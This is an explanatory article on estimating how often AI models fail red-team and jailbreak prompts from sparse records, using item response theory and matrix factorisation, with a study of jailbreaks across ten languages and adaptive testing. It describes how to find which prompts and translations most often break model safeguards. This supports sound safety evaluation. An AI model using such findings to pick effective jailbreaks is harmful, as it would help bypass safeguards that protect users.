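# Predicting which AI models fail on which prompts from sparse red-team records

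## The table of models and prompts, and the basic ways to fill it

Red-teaming an AI model means sending it prompts chosen to draw out unsafe replies, in order to find its weaknesses before someone exploits them. A person or a program then judges whether each reply was unsafe. A red-team record logs the prompt, the model that received it, and the verdict. Records accumulate quickly, but so do models and prompts, and often nobody has tried a particular prompt on a particular model. The methods for estimating the missing verdict come from two older fields, psychometrics (the statistics of exams and psychological tests) and the study of recommender systems (programs that predict what a customer will like from what other customers liked).

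### From records to a table

The table has a row for each model and a column for each prompt, and each record belongs in one cell. Stanford University's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls this table a response matrix and notes that red-team data naturally fit it, with each entry marked safe or unsafe. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a community repository of evaluation results, the maintainers built such a table by reading a single correct-or-incorrect field from each stored record. For one benchmark (a fixed, published set of test items), the table covered 55 models and 350 items.

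A cell may hold no trial, one trial or many. For each cell, we want to know the failure rate, which is the probability that the model answers the prompt unsafely under stated sampling settings. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. A single verdict is therefore only one random sample from which to estimate the failure rate.

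How full the table is depends mostly on the testing budget. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used a complete table of 77 models by 1,000 prompts (77,000 cells). People had written the prompts to red-team Anthropic's models. They note that a full pass over modern safety benchmarks can take hundreds of thousands of replies. Live red-teamers don't have the budget for that. A tester writes a prompt for the model at hand, and perhaps nobody sends it to another. With 20 models and 1,000 prompts, trying each prompt on only one model leaves 95% of the table empty.

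Tables can also have gaps because models were tested at different times. Stanford University's chapter cites LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose table of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8% full because older models were tested on earlier, smaller problem sets. Since newer models tend to be more capable, the missing entries are related to the models' capability. Red-team logs have a more awkward version of this problem, because testers choose prompts they expect to make a model fail.

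### Known pairs, new prompts, new models

"Predicting an empty cell" covers three different tasks.

In the known-pair task, the model has trials on other prompts and the prompt has trials on other models, so the table holds evidence about both. This is the setting of matrix completion. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal of matrix completion as estimating the expected entry of an unobserved cell.

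A new prompt has an empty column, and the rest of the table can't be used to work out whether the prompt is weak or dangerous. The evidence has to come from outside the table, usually from the prompt's wording. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) applies this approach to ordinary test questions, using a program that predicts a question's difficulty from its content, and reports experiments on 22 benchmarks and 172 language models.

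A new model has an empty row. To predict its failures, one can use either outside evidence, such as which model it descends from, or a handful of fresh trials. The trials turn the problem back into the known-pair task, but with very few results in the row. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) uses fresh trials. It divides the table into anchor models, which already have many results, and target models, which have scores for only a small fraction of the prompts.

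Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. A held-out test hides part of the record during fitting and then checks the predictions against it. The hidden part must match the task: scattered cells for known models on known prompts, whole columns for new prompts, and whole rows for new models. If a researcher hides only scattered cells, every prompt in the test still has results from other models in the fitted data, so the test doesn't measure how well the method predicts failures on new prompts.

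### An example in log-odds

Suppose testers have tried two prompts on model A many times and found that it fails 20% of the time on prompt 1 and 50% of the time on prompt 2. Model B fails 50% of the time on prompt 1, and nobody has tried it on prompt 2.

Adding percentage points to a failure rate can give an impossible prediction. Prompt 2 raised A's failure rate by 30 points, and adding 30 points to B's gives a plausible 80%, but adding them to a rate of 80% would give 110%. Adding log-odds instead avoids this problem, because they run from minus to plus infinity, with 50% at zero. The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

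| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% (log-odds −1.39) | 50% (log-odds 0) |
| Model B | 50% (log-odds 0) | untried |

For model A, going from prompt 1 to prompt 2 adds 1.39 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by four. An additive rule assumes the same step for model B, so B's log-odds rise from 0 to 1.39, and σ(1.39) is 80%. The rule has three free numbers: a starting level, a step between models, and a step between prompts. The three filled cells determine these numbers exactly, so the 80% is a prediction that a trial could refute.

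Now suppose B's developer had trained it on prompts like prompt 2, and testers find that B fails that prompt at only 10%. The log-odds are −2.20 where the rule gave +1.39. Re-estimating the steps won't help. Under an additive rule the prompt's contribution cancels whenever two models face the same prompt, so whichever model is safer on one prompt is safer on all of them; here A is safer on prompt 1 and B on prompt 2. Stanford University's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, discusses this requirement under the name of single cancellation, and gives the example of a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding. The chapter adds a point that favours AI testing over exams. A person meets each exam question about once, so nobody ever observes the probability of a right answer, whereas testers can put one prompt to one model a hundred times and see whether the additive pattern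 holds. (A hundred is better than ten. One failure in ten against five in ten would not rule out luck.)

Adding a second factor corrects the fit. Each model gets another number for its training against prompts of this sort, 0 for A and 1 for B, and each prompt gets a matching number, 0 for prompt 1 and −3.6 for prompt 2. The new prediction is the additive prediction plus the product of these two numbers. The product is zero in three of the cells, so their predictions don't change. The prediction for B on prompt 2 becomes 1.4 − 3.6 = −2.2, or 10%.

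This proves nothing by itself, because we added one number to explain one surprising cell. The second factor becomes useful when B also does unexpectedly well on other prompts like prompt 2, or when other models with similar training show the same dip. Before running B on prompt 2, nobody could have told from the three filled cells that the additive guess would be so far off.

### Rasch and the two-parameter model

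Psychometricians know the additive rule as the Rasch model, or the one-parameter model of item response theory (IRT), a family of models that predict a response from the test-taker's level and the item's properties. Each AI model has a robustness θ, and each prompt has a difficulty b:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sigma(b - \theta)$$

A model whose robustness equals the prompt's difficulty fails half the time. In the example, if B has θ = 0 and prompt 1 has b = 0, then A has θ = 1.39 and prompt 2 has b = 1.39, and the formula gives all three known rates and the predicted 80%. "Difficulty" here means how hard it is for a model to answer safely, so even fairly robust models fail prompts with a high b. Most of the literature codes a safe reply as 1 and writes its probability as σ(θ − b), which is the same model because the probabilities of a safe reply and a failure sum to 1.

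The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a discrimination a for each prompt:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sigma\big(a(b - \theta)\big), \qquad a > 0$$

Discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability of failure falls as a model's robustness rises past the prompt's difficulty, b. A model whose robustness is one unit above the prompt's difficulty has a 38% chance of failing if a is 0.5, 27% if a is 1, and 12% if a is 2. Setting a = 1 for every prompt gives the Rasch model.

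Which prompts a model failed affects its estimated level under the 2PL, but not under the Rasch model. Truong and Koyejo (2025) prove in *AI Measurement Science* that under the Rasch model, a test-taker's total score is a sufficient statistic for its level, so once we know how many prompts in a given set it failed, knowing which ones adds nothing. Under the 2PL, as *Position* (2025) points out, two models with equal accuracy can receive different values of θ if their errors fall on items with different discriminations.

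For safety prompts, the evidence favours the 2PL. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of eight benchmarks, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Spagliardi and colleagues also chose the 2PL, for the same reason.

Either version improves on a raw failure share when models have faced different prompts. A model that fails on five of ten severe prompts may be more robust than one that fails on two of ten mild prompts. Unlike the raw share, θ accounts for this difference in severity.

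Neither version, however, can reproduce the case where B's special training reversed the order of the two models. The gap in log-odds between A and B on any prompt equals a times the difference in their θs, so a positive a can change the size of the gap but not its sign. A negative a for prompt 2 would allow the reversal, but it would also mean that *more* robust models fail that prompt more often, and θ would no longer be a useful measure of robustness.

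### Factor vectors, and why IRT is a low-rank model

Matrix factorisation, the method that recommender systems made familiar, generalises the repair used in the example. For model i and prompt j,

$$\text{log-odds}_{ij} = \mu + m_i + p_j + u_i \cdot v_j$$

where μ is an overall level, m the model effect, p the prompt effect, and u and v are short lists of K numbers, the latent factors. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Nobody has to name the factors in advance. The fitting procedure adjusts all the numbers until the predicted rates agree as well as possible with the verdicts in the filled cells, and if the models trained against one sort of prompt do better on that sort than their general robustness suggests, a factor can absorb the pattern. To fill an empty cell, one looks up the numbers for its row and column and does the sum.

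Written this way, IRT turns out to be a special case. A table has low rank if it is the sum of a few simple tables, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row of numbers. The 2PL's log-odds expand to

$$a_j(b_j - \theta_i) = 1 \cdot (a_j b_j) + (-\theta_i) \cdot a_j$$

which is two such products, one per term, so the whole table has rank two at most, however many models and prompts it contains. The same goes for Rasch, with every a equal to 1. With K latent factors and the two separate effects, the rank is at most K + 2. It is the log-odds that have this simple structure. The failure rates do not in general share it, because the logistic function bends them.

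Truong and Koyejo state a theorem that the Rasch model is the same as a one-factor logistic model that gives every item the same loading. *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory (2022)* notes that a common way of completing a table of zeros and ones is exactly the joint maximum-likelihood estimation that psychometricians use to fit the Rasch model.

Fisch and colleagues stress that although a valid IRT model implies a very low-rank table of log-odds, a low-rank table need not come from an IRT model. They imagine a target model that resembles one anchor model on mathematics prompts and a different anchor on creative writing. A single θ has to average over the two resemblances, while a factorisation can use the first anchor for some columns and the second for others.

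IRT and matrix completion developed separately. Georg Rasch published his model for psychological tests in 1960. Matrix completion became famous through the Netflix Prize, a contest opened in 2006 to predict customers' film ratings from their existing ones. In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues used IRT to reduce the cost of testing language models. Their method, tinyBenchmarks, estimates a model's score on a large benchmark from its answers to a small anchor set of questions, about 1 to 3% of the whole. IRT had been used in machine learning before then, but the safety studies of 2026 cite tinyBenchmarks as a forerunner.

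### Few models, many prompts, and regularisation

AI safety tables have far more prompts than models, whereas an exam board may have thousands of candidates for a few dozen questions. Stanford University lists a table for BeaverTails, a collection of prompts with safety annotations, that has 15 models and 33,432 items. A 2PL fit to this table would need 66,864 prompt parameters, with the two for each prompt estimated from at most 15 verdicts.

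Fitting by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed verdicts most probable, breaks down quickly under these conditions. If a prompt was tried once on each of three models and all three failed, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite, and the fit predicts with certainty that a fourth model will fail too. Chen and colleagues note that no finite estimate exists for any row or column whose observed entries are all alike. The estimate of discrimination, a, can also grow without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that this happens when a prompt splits the tested models perfectly, with every weaker model failing and every stronger one safe, because the fit keeps improving as the curve approaches a vertical step.

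Regularisation fixes this by adding a penalty for extreme values, which is equivalent to a prior distribution over the values that were plausible before any verdict came in. Suppose the three models all have θ = 0, and the prior for b is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best estimate of b is now 0.88, and the predicted failure rate for a similar fourth model is 71%. With thirty failures out of thirty, the predicted rate would be 92%, because the prior has less influence as the number of trials grows.

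Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much the priors help. They split their models into two halves at random, fitted a 2PL to each half, took the 25 most discriminating prompts from one fit, and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Adding priors raised the share that remained from 28% to 68% on AdvBench and from 38% to 76% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Without priors, then, most of the top prompts' apparent discrimination was due to which models happened to be in the sample.

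Adding more prompts does not make up for having too few models, and may leave a permanent bias in the estimates. Chen and colleagues discuss this as the Neyman–Scott phenomenon. If one side of the table keeps growing while the other stays fixed, each new row or column adds its own unknown parameter, and the joint estimates do not converge to the true values.

In the smallest case, which can be worked by hand, we try two models once each on an endless supply of prompts and fit the Rasch model. Prompts on which both models got the same verdict receive infinite difficulties and drop out. For each remaining prompt, the best-fitting difficulty lies exactly midway between the two θs, so the fit uses only half the gap between the models to explain a split that the whole gap produced. To match how often the splits go each way, the estimated gap has to be twice the true one. If model B really has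 four times A's odds of failure, as on prompt 1 above, the estimate is sixteen times, and more prompts don't correct it. A prior on the difficulties counters this, and so do the conditional and marginal methods that Chen and colleagues mention, which remove the growing set of difficulties from the estimation.

Regularisation pulls estimates towards the middle, which is a drawback because a red-teamer may care most about the extremes, such as a prompt that nearly every model fails. The strength of the pull is normally chosen with a held-out test. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a large simulation study of how often such fits go wrong. The researchers generated artificial tables with properties taken from six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions. Classical estimators could become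 infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions can easily arise in red-teaming, where a table may hold a dozen models from three or four families.

### Connectedness

Some empty cells cannot be predicted even with unlimited trials in the filled ones. Suppose testers have tried models A and B only on prompts 1 and 2, and models C and D only on prompts 3 and 4. Adding 5 to the robustness of C and D and to the difficulty of prompts 3 and 4 leaves every difference b − θ in the filled cells unchanged, so the old and new values fit the records equally well. But the change lowers the predicted log-odds for C on prompt 1 by 5, enough to turn 50% into less than 1%.

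We can check whether a table has this problem by drawing a dot for each model and each prompt, with a line wherever a trial exists. Chen and colleagues prove that the Rasch parameters are identifiable if and only if a path of lines connects every dot to every other. Two models can therefore be compared without sharing a prompt if, for example, each shares one with a third model. The same paper compares the voting of United States senators who never served together in this way, through senators who overlapped with both.

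The gaps don't have to be random, either, as long as whether a cell is empty doesn't depend on the outcome it would have shown. In simulations with 5,000 rows and 200 columns, Chen and colleagues left half of the table empty in large rectangular blocks and recovered the log-odds with a mean squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.068 when they emptied about half the cells at random. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) studies the random case, in which each test-taker is given each item with some fixed probability.

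The live log of twenty models and 1,000 prompts fails the test because each prompt was tried on only one model. Drawn as a graph, it splits into twenty separate stars, one around each model. We cannot tell from the log whether a model with few failures is robust or just met weak prompts. Sending one of the old prompts to the other nineteen models would take nineteen trials and connect the whole graph. That is enough for identifiability in principle, but every comparison between models would then rest on a single prompt, so in practice one wants a few dozen shared prompts, each with repeated trials. Latent factors require still more overlap, because a group of models and prompts can then be out of line with the rest in several ways at once, and a single link is not enough to correct them all.

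Without shared prompts, comparing the two groups of models requires a further assumption, such as that the groups are equally robust on average or that prompts with similar wording have similar difficulty. This assumption can go unnoticed in standard software. A regularised fit to a disconnected table raises no error and returns a full set of predictions because the prior supplies the assumption, usually by pulling both groups towards the same average.

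### AUC, calibration and log loss

Two properties of a set of predictions matter, and a method can have either without the other.

AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher predicted rate than a randomly chosen safe reply, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. For example, about 10% of the cells predicted at 10% should fail.

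Log loss responds to both. If y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe reply, and p is the predicted failure rate, then over n held-out trials

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum \big[\, y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p) \,\big]$$

Lower log loss is better, and a confident mistake increases it sharply. A failure predicted at 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, while one predicted at 50% adds 0.7. Maximum likelihood optimises the same quantity for the Rasch model, apart from the sign and the division by n, but here it is computed on trials not used in the fit.

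In a hypothetical set of 1,000 held-out trials, 500 come from cells with a true failure rate of 2% and 500 from cells with a true failure rate of 10%. The observed failures match these rates exactly, with 10 in the first group and 50 in the second. Three forecasters make predictions for these trials.

| Forecast for the two halves | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 20% and 60% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
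| 6% for every cell | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The forecast in the middle row ranks the cells correctly but overstates every rate by a factor of six or more. Its AUC equals that of the correct forecast because AUC depends only on the order. Its log loss is worse than that of predicting 6% for every cell, which gets the average right but doesn't distinguish between cells.

Fits to red-team records are likely to rank well but predict the wrong failure rates, because a fit to records from unusually effective prompts can learn which models are weaker while overestimating how often all of them fail. Such a fit may be good enough for choosing which pairs to test next, but not for estimating how often a deployed model will fail. AUC measures only the ranking, so reporting it alone would hide this error. A fair comparison also needs a baseline, and the natural one when the model and prompt are both known is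 the additive rule, which uses a model effect plus a prompt effect. If a factor model cannot beat this rule on held-out cells, its extra factors have not improved the prediction.

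## Jailbreak prompts in ten languages: one latent-factor model, three held-out tests

People write jailbreak prompts to make an AI model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt that fails in English may work in Swahili, so every translation needs its own column in the table, but testers fill few of these columns. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, most languages are largely absent from existing evaluations, and a model's safety in English may not match its behaviour in other languages.

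In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) filled almost all of a ten-language table and fitted an IRT model to it. They then hid parts of the table in three ways to test how well the model predicted them.

The prompts come from MultiJail, a public set of 315 English prompts with translations into nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. These 3,150 prompts are the columns of the data table. The 61 rows are configurations, each pairing one AI model with one sampling setting, mainly temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. The configurations use only 16 base models, mostly small and fast ones, from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, for 1.9 million replies in all. GPT-5.2 judged the replies, and on a sample of 300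 it agreed with two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for a Claude configuration to 28.1% for a Grok one.

### The terms of the formula

The formula extends the 2PL with three language terms. For model i, prompt j and language L, with failure coded as 1,

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sigma\big(a_j\,[(b_j + \gamma_L + \tau_{jL}) - (\theta_i + \delta_{iL})]\big)$$

Discrimination a, difficulty b and robustness θ mean what they do in the 2PL. The language difficulty γ shifts every prompt in a language by the same amount for every model. The model-by-language term δ raises or lowers one model's robustness in one language, and a negative value means the model is less safe there than expected from its English results. The prompt-by-language gap τ makes one prompt harder or easier for all models to answer safely in one language. In English all three language terms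 are zero, which leaves an ordinary 2PL.

In an invented example with a = 1, b = −1 and θ = 1, the model fails the English prompt 12% of the time. If Swahili has γ = 0.3, the prompt's gap there is τ = 1, and the model's deficit is δ = −0.2, the bracketed term rises from −2 to −0.5 and the failure rate rises to 38%.

The formula needs δ because model families fail most in different languages. GPT models often fail most in Swahili or Javanese. Grok fails most in English (22.0%) and least in Bengali (12.3%). Across all families, 22 of the 61 configurations fail most in English. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only looked safe in low-resource languages (those with little training text) because it had misunderstood the prompts. They found misunderstandings in 2.2% of the replies they audited, and removing those replies changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

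Mistranslation produced some of the largest values of τ. In Bengali, one prompt about stealing a car became a question about warming up a car, and the configurations failed it 57% of the time. Its gap in Bengali is 8.2, which reflects the changed question and not a change in the models' safety. Such cases are rare, and translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. The cause of a gap hardly matters for prediction, as long as the same gap appears when a new model is tested on the same translation.

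### Anchor prompts and a sparse prior

As in a disconnected table, different values can fit equally well. Adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ leaves all the failure rates unchanged, so we cannot tell from the replies alone whether Swahili is hard in general or each of the 315 prompts happens to be harder in Swahili.

Zhang and colleagues resolve this with anchor prompts, which they assume are about equally difficult in every language after removing the general shift. To choose them, they set aside prompts that were almost always or almost never answered safely, compared each remaining prompt's fitted difficulty and discrimination in English with those in each other language, and kept the 40 that changed least. A tight prior keeps τ very close to zero for these prompts, so γ has to account for any shift they show in Swahili.

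The other 275 prompts get a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values of τ strongly towards zero but lets a few stay large if the data support them. The model needs this prior because the gaps make up 2,835 of its roughly 4,100 free parameters. The absolute correlation between a language's γ and its average τ was 0.19 with an ordinary normal prior and 0.08 with the horseshoe. On XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, the horseshoe cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.18.

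To test how reliable the anchors are, the researchers simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted. When half of the prompts had shifted, some harder and some easier in equal numbers, only 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When the same half had all become harder, 60% were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. If half the prompts move together, it is hard to tell which half moved. The real gaps seem to lie between these cases, with 59% positive and 41% negative. In a simulation with that mix, 27% of the anchors were wrong when half the prompts had shifted.

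Even with the anchors, adding the same amount to a language's γ and to every model's δ in that language also changes no prediction. Only the priors determine how much of such a shift is attributed to the language being hard and how much to the models being weak in it. Both ambiguities limit what one can conclude about why a model fails in Swahili, but they do much less harm to predictions, which depend only on the sums.

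### Ten runs per cell, and one safety factor

Before choosing ten runs per cell, Zhang and colleagues simulated tables in which a single known factor produced the failures. The first principal component, the one pattern that accounts for the most variation across a table, recovered 24% of the variance with one run per cell, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty.

The rise is about what averaging would produce. When the factor accounts for 24% of the variance, noise accounts for a little over three times as much. Averaging ten runs divides the noise variance by ten, which alone would raise the factor's share to 76%. Zhang and colleagues first presented these percentages as results from the real replies, but the revised version of their paper describes the data as simulated. The percentages are therefore a reason to repeat runs, but not evidence that real safety failures have one cause.

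That evidence comes from a factor analysis of the real table. The first factor's eigenvalue, a measure of how much variation it accounts for, was 7.4 times the second's, and the researchers had set 3 as the minimum for fitting a single θ to all kinds of harm. After the fit, errors on prompts in the same harm category had an average correlation of only 0.03, below the usual warning level of 0.2. On XSafety the eigenvalue ratio was 3.3, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. But they ran each XSafety prompt only once, and in their simulation noise hid most of a factor after a single run, so the low ratio may reflect noisy cells as well as extra factors. MultiJail also mostly tests whether models refuse, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors across eight more varied safety benchmarks.

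### Seven predictors

The researchers compared the full IRT fit with a version without τ and with five plain averages. They hid a random fifth of the data in the random test, all data from one language at a time in the language test, and all data from one model family at a time in the family test. The table gives the AUC averaged over the rounds of each test.

| Predictor | Random | Language hidden | Family hidden |
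|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Language average | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Model average | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Model-by-language average | 0.711 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Prompt-by-language average | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| IRT without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Full IRT | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

In the random test, the main baseline is the prompt-by-language average, which measures how often the other configurations failed the same translation. It reaches 0.894 without any information about the model in question because prompts differ so much in difficulty. The full IRT fit also uses the model's robustness and reaches 0.939. Without τ it falls to 0.887, slightly below the average, so a prompt's general difficulty plus a common shift for the language evidently predicts failure less well than the record of that particular translation.

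None of the five averages combines a model effect with a prompt effect, as the additive rule does, but Zhang and colleagues fitted a model very close to that rule. Within one language, θ + δ is a single number per configuration and b + γ + τ is a single number per prompt, so if every discrimination equals 1, the formula is the additive rule, fitted in each language with some regularisation. They compared this version with the 2PL only on the data used for fitting. Dividing their log-likelihoods by the number of replies gives a log loss of 0.157 for the additive version and 0.149 for the 2PL. The discriminations reduce the log loss by only about 5%, so most of the lead over the prompt-by-language average probably comes from adding a model effect.

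A similar model for knowledge questions also beat its baselines modestly. *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) covers 25 language models in 29 languages and reports log loss on unobserved cells 11–16% lower than that of the strongest baseline built from accuracy averages.

### Near-copies in the random test

Fourteen of the 16 base models appear at four temperatures each. If the random test hides a cell from one of these configurations, there is an over 99% chance that the training data still contains the corresponding cell for the same model at one or more of the other three temperatures. Configurations of the same model are nearly identical. Their values of θ differ by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for different base models with almost equal failure rates. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues attributed an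 average of only 2.6% of the variance to temperature.

The training data may also have contained closer copies of the hidden data. Zhang and colleagues say the test was meant to predict missing cells, but they describe the hidden data as randomly sampled observations. Their BIC, a model-selection score whose penalty grows with the sample size, implies a sample of 1.9 million, so the fit treated each reply as an observation. If the test hid individual replies rather than whole cells, nearly every hidden reply had other runs of the same cell in the training data.

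Siblings in the table inflate the formula's score only to a limited extent, because the formula has no parameter for how one model behaves on one prompt and so cannot directly copy a sibling's result. The siblings' replies only help to estimate the prompt's difficulty, along with those of about 45 other configurations, and they help the prompt-by-language average in the same way. A matrix factorisation with several latent factors per model could copy much more, so this test would overstate its performance more. The ordering of the predictors is therefore probably sound, but 0.939 is too optimistic for a base model without near-copies in the table.

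Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with the 16 base models at one setting each. The robustness ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.993), 6 of the 16 models failed most in English, about the same share as before, and theft remained the category with the largest gaps. These findings concern the fitted parameters, and the check includes no held-out predictions, so it does not address the objection about near-copies. A test that hid a cell for all temperatures of a base model at once would address it.

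Calibration has the same limitation. In the random test, the full fit's predicted rates followed the observed rates most closely, while the version without τ overestimated safety. In their checks on the fitted parameters, the researchers report a correlation of 0.80 between predicted and observed rates, with a root-mean-square error of 13.6 percentage points. Part of that error is noise in the observed rates, since a rate measured from ten runs of a cell with a true failure rate of 10% has a standard error of 9.5 points. The error is still large for a table where most configurations fail less than 10% of the time, so a prediction for a single cell is rough.

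### A hidden language

With a whole language hidden, the IRT fit still reaches 0.875 (between 0.765 and 0.910, depending on the language) because it estimates each model's robustness and each prompt's difficulty from the other nine languages. Without any data in the hidden language, the prior keeps the gaps τ near zero, so the two IRT versions score the same.

The 0.500 for the language-based averages makes this result look stronger than it is. If Swahili is hidden, there is no average for Swahili prompts, so these predictors had no data to use. The comparison omits the obvious substitute, the prompt's average over the other nine languages. That average would probably do far better than chance, and adding a model effect to it would bring it close to the IRT version without τ. The model-by-language average also did not fall back on the plain model average, which scores 0.701 in the same test.

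A fit that estimated a prompt's missing gap from its gaps in other languages might beat 0.875. Two components explain 53% of the variation in τ across the nine non-English languages, and the first affects all nine in about the same way, so a prompt with an unusual gap in Thai and Korean is likely to have one in Swahili. Harm category would help little, because language and category together explain only 8% of the variation in τ.

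Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give a reason not to expect too much from such borrowing. They fitted separate IRT models to the results of 102 language models on the same maths problems in 11 languages. Under the 2PL, the rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.48 for item difficulty and only about 0.10 for discrimination. Safety prompts may behave differently, but the low correlation for discrimination points to a weak point in the formula, which lets a prompt's difficulty change with the language but keeps its discrimination the same in all ten. On MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues checked for prompts whose shift depends on how robust the model is, as it would if discrimination changed. On average, the check flagged an ordinary prompt in 5.6 of the nine languages and an anchor in 3.0.

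This test matches the situation of a lab that has tested its models in nine languages and wants to know which prompts to worry about in a tenth. A lab with only English results, which is probably more common, would have much less to go on. The fit cannot estimate γ without replies in the hidden language, though an error in γ affects the AUC only to the extent that prompts differ in discrimination. Grok's rate drops from 22.0% in English to 12.3% in Bengali, which shows how far off a predicted rate could be even when the AUC is good.

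### A hidden model family

When a whole family is hidden, the prompt-by-language average has the highest AUC, at 0.863 compared with 0.834 for the full IRT fit. Zhang and colleagues explain that hiding a family removes the observations needed to place it on the robustness scale, while the prompt averages from the other four families remain available. This explains why the IRT fit loses its advantage, but not why it scores lower than the average, which also has no information about the new family's robustness.

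The regularisation may explain the rest. With a family hidden, each prompt-by-language average is still based on roughly 370 to 570 replies, enough to be reliable without a prior, whereas the IRT fit pulls most gaps towards zero. The fit also has to assume a robustness value for the new family, and when discriminations differ, a wrong value changes the order of the prompts as well as the level. Including the gaps (τ) still improved the prediction for every hidden family, by 0.027 on average, so a translation that is unusually dangerous for four families tends to be so for the fifth.

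The average dropped from 0.894 in the random test to 0.863 here. Because the average doesn't use the model's identity, this drop roughly shows how much the near-copies had helped. However, it also reflects the change from ranking cells across all families to ranking them within one.

The family test simulates testing a new developer's first model, which has no relatives in the table and no trials of its own. A tester of such a model should start with the prompts that most often succeeded against other models, and does not need IRT to find them. A new release from a known developer is an easier case, but none of the three tests covers it, because none hides one base model while keeping the rest of its family.

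The test also includes no observations from the new family, so it cannot show how much a few would help. Twenty replies to randomly chosen prompts would usually distinguish a configuration that fails 28% of the time from one that fails 2%, the two extremes in this table. The IRT fit could use those replies to adjust its predictions for every other prompt, while the prompt-by-language average would hardly change.

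## Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models: placing a new model with a few prompts

When Zhang and colleagues held out a whole model family, they had no replies from the model they wanted to predict. A tester can usually get at least a few. Two 2026 studies measured how many replies it takes to recover a new model's score on a safety benchmark, and whether choosing the prompts carefully works better than picking them at random.

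Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to up to 192 chat models, collecting about a million replies. They took one reply from each model to each prompt at temperature zero and scored it with the benchmark's own judge. Five of the benchmarks contain harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite false answers, and Health-ORSC contains health prompts that test what the researchers call contextual harm. A failure is any reply the benchmark penalises, so a model fails on OR-Bench-Hard by refusing.

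Spagliardi and colleagues covered six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. They took four tables from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and collected the other two themselves for about $100. Both teams fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, so each model has one robustness θ per benchmark.

### Choosing the next prompt

Adaptive testing is a loop. We estimate the new model's robustness, send the prompt whose reply should improve the estimate most, record the verdict, and estimate again. Fisher information measures how much a reply should help. For a prompt with discrimination a and predicted failure rate p, it is

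$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, where the outcome is least certain. The factor a² favours sharply discriminating prompts.

Suppose we have estimated a and b for four prompts from earlier models' results. The last three columns give each prompt's information at the successive estimates of θ in the steps below.

| Prompt | a | b | At θ = 0 | At θ = 0.75 | At θ = 0.61 |
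|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | sent | sent |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.60 | sent |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Before any reply, the best estimate is the prior mean, θ = 0, with a standard error of 1. Prompt 1 has the least certain outcome, at 50%, but prompt 2 gives three times as much information because its curve is twice as steep. We send prompt 2, which a model at θ = 0 would fail 73% of the time, and the reply is safe.

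The new estimate is the θ that best reconciles the prior with the replies so far. In the version that Spagliardi and colleagues use, with a standard normal prior, it solves

$$\theta = \sum_j a_j\,(p_j - y_j)$$

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe reply, and each p depends on θ. One safe reply to prompt 2 gives θ = 0.75. The standard error is one over the square root of 1 plus the total information, and it falls to 0.72.

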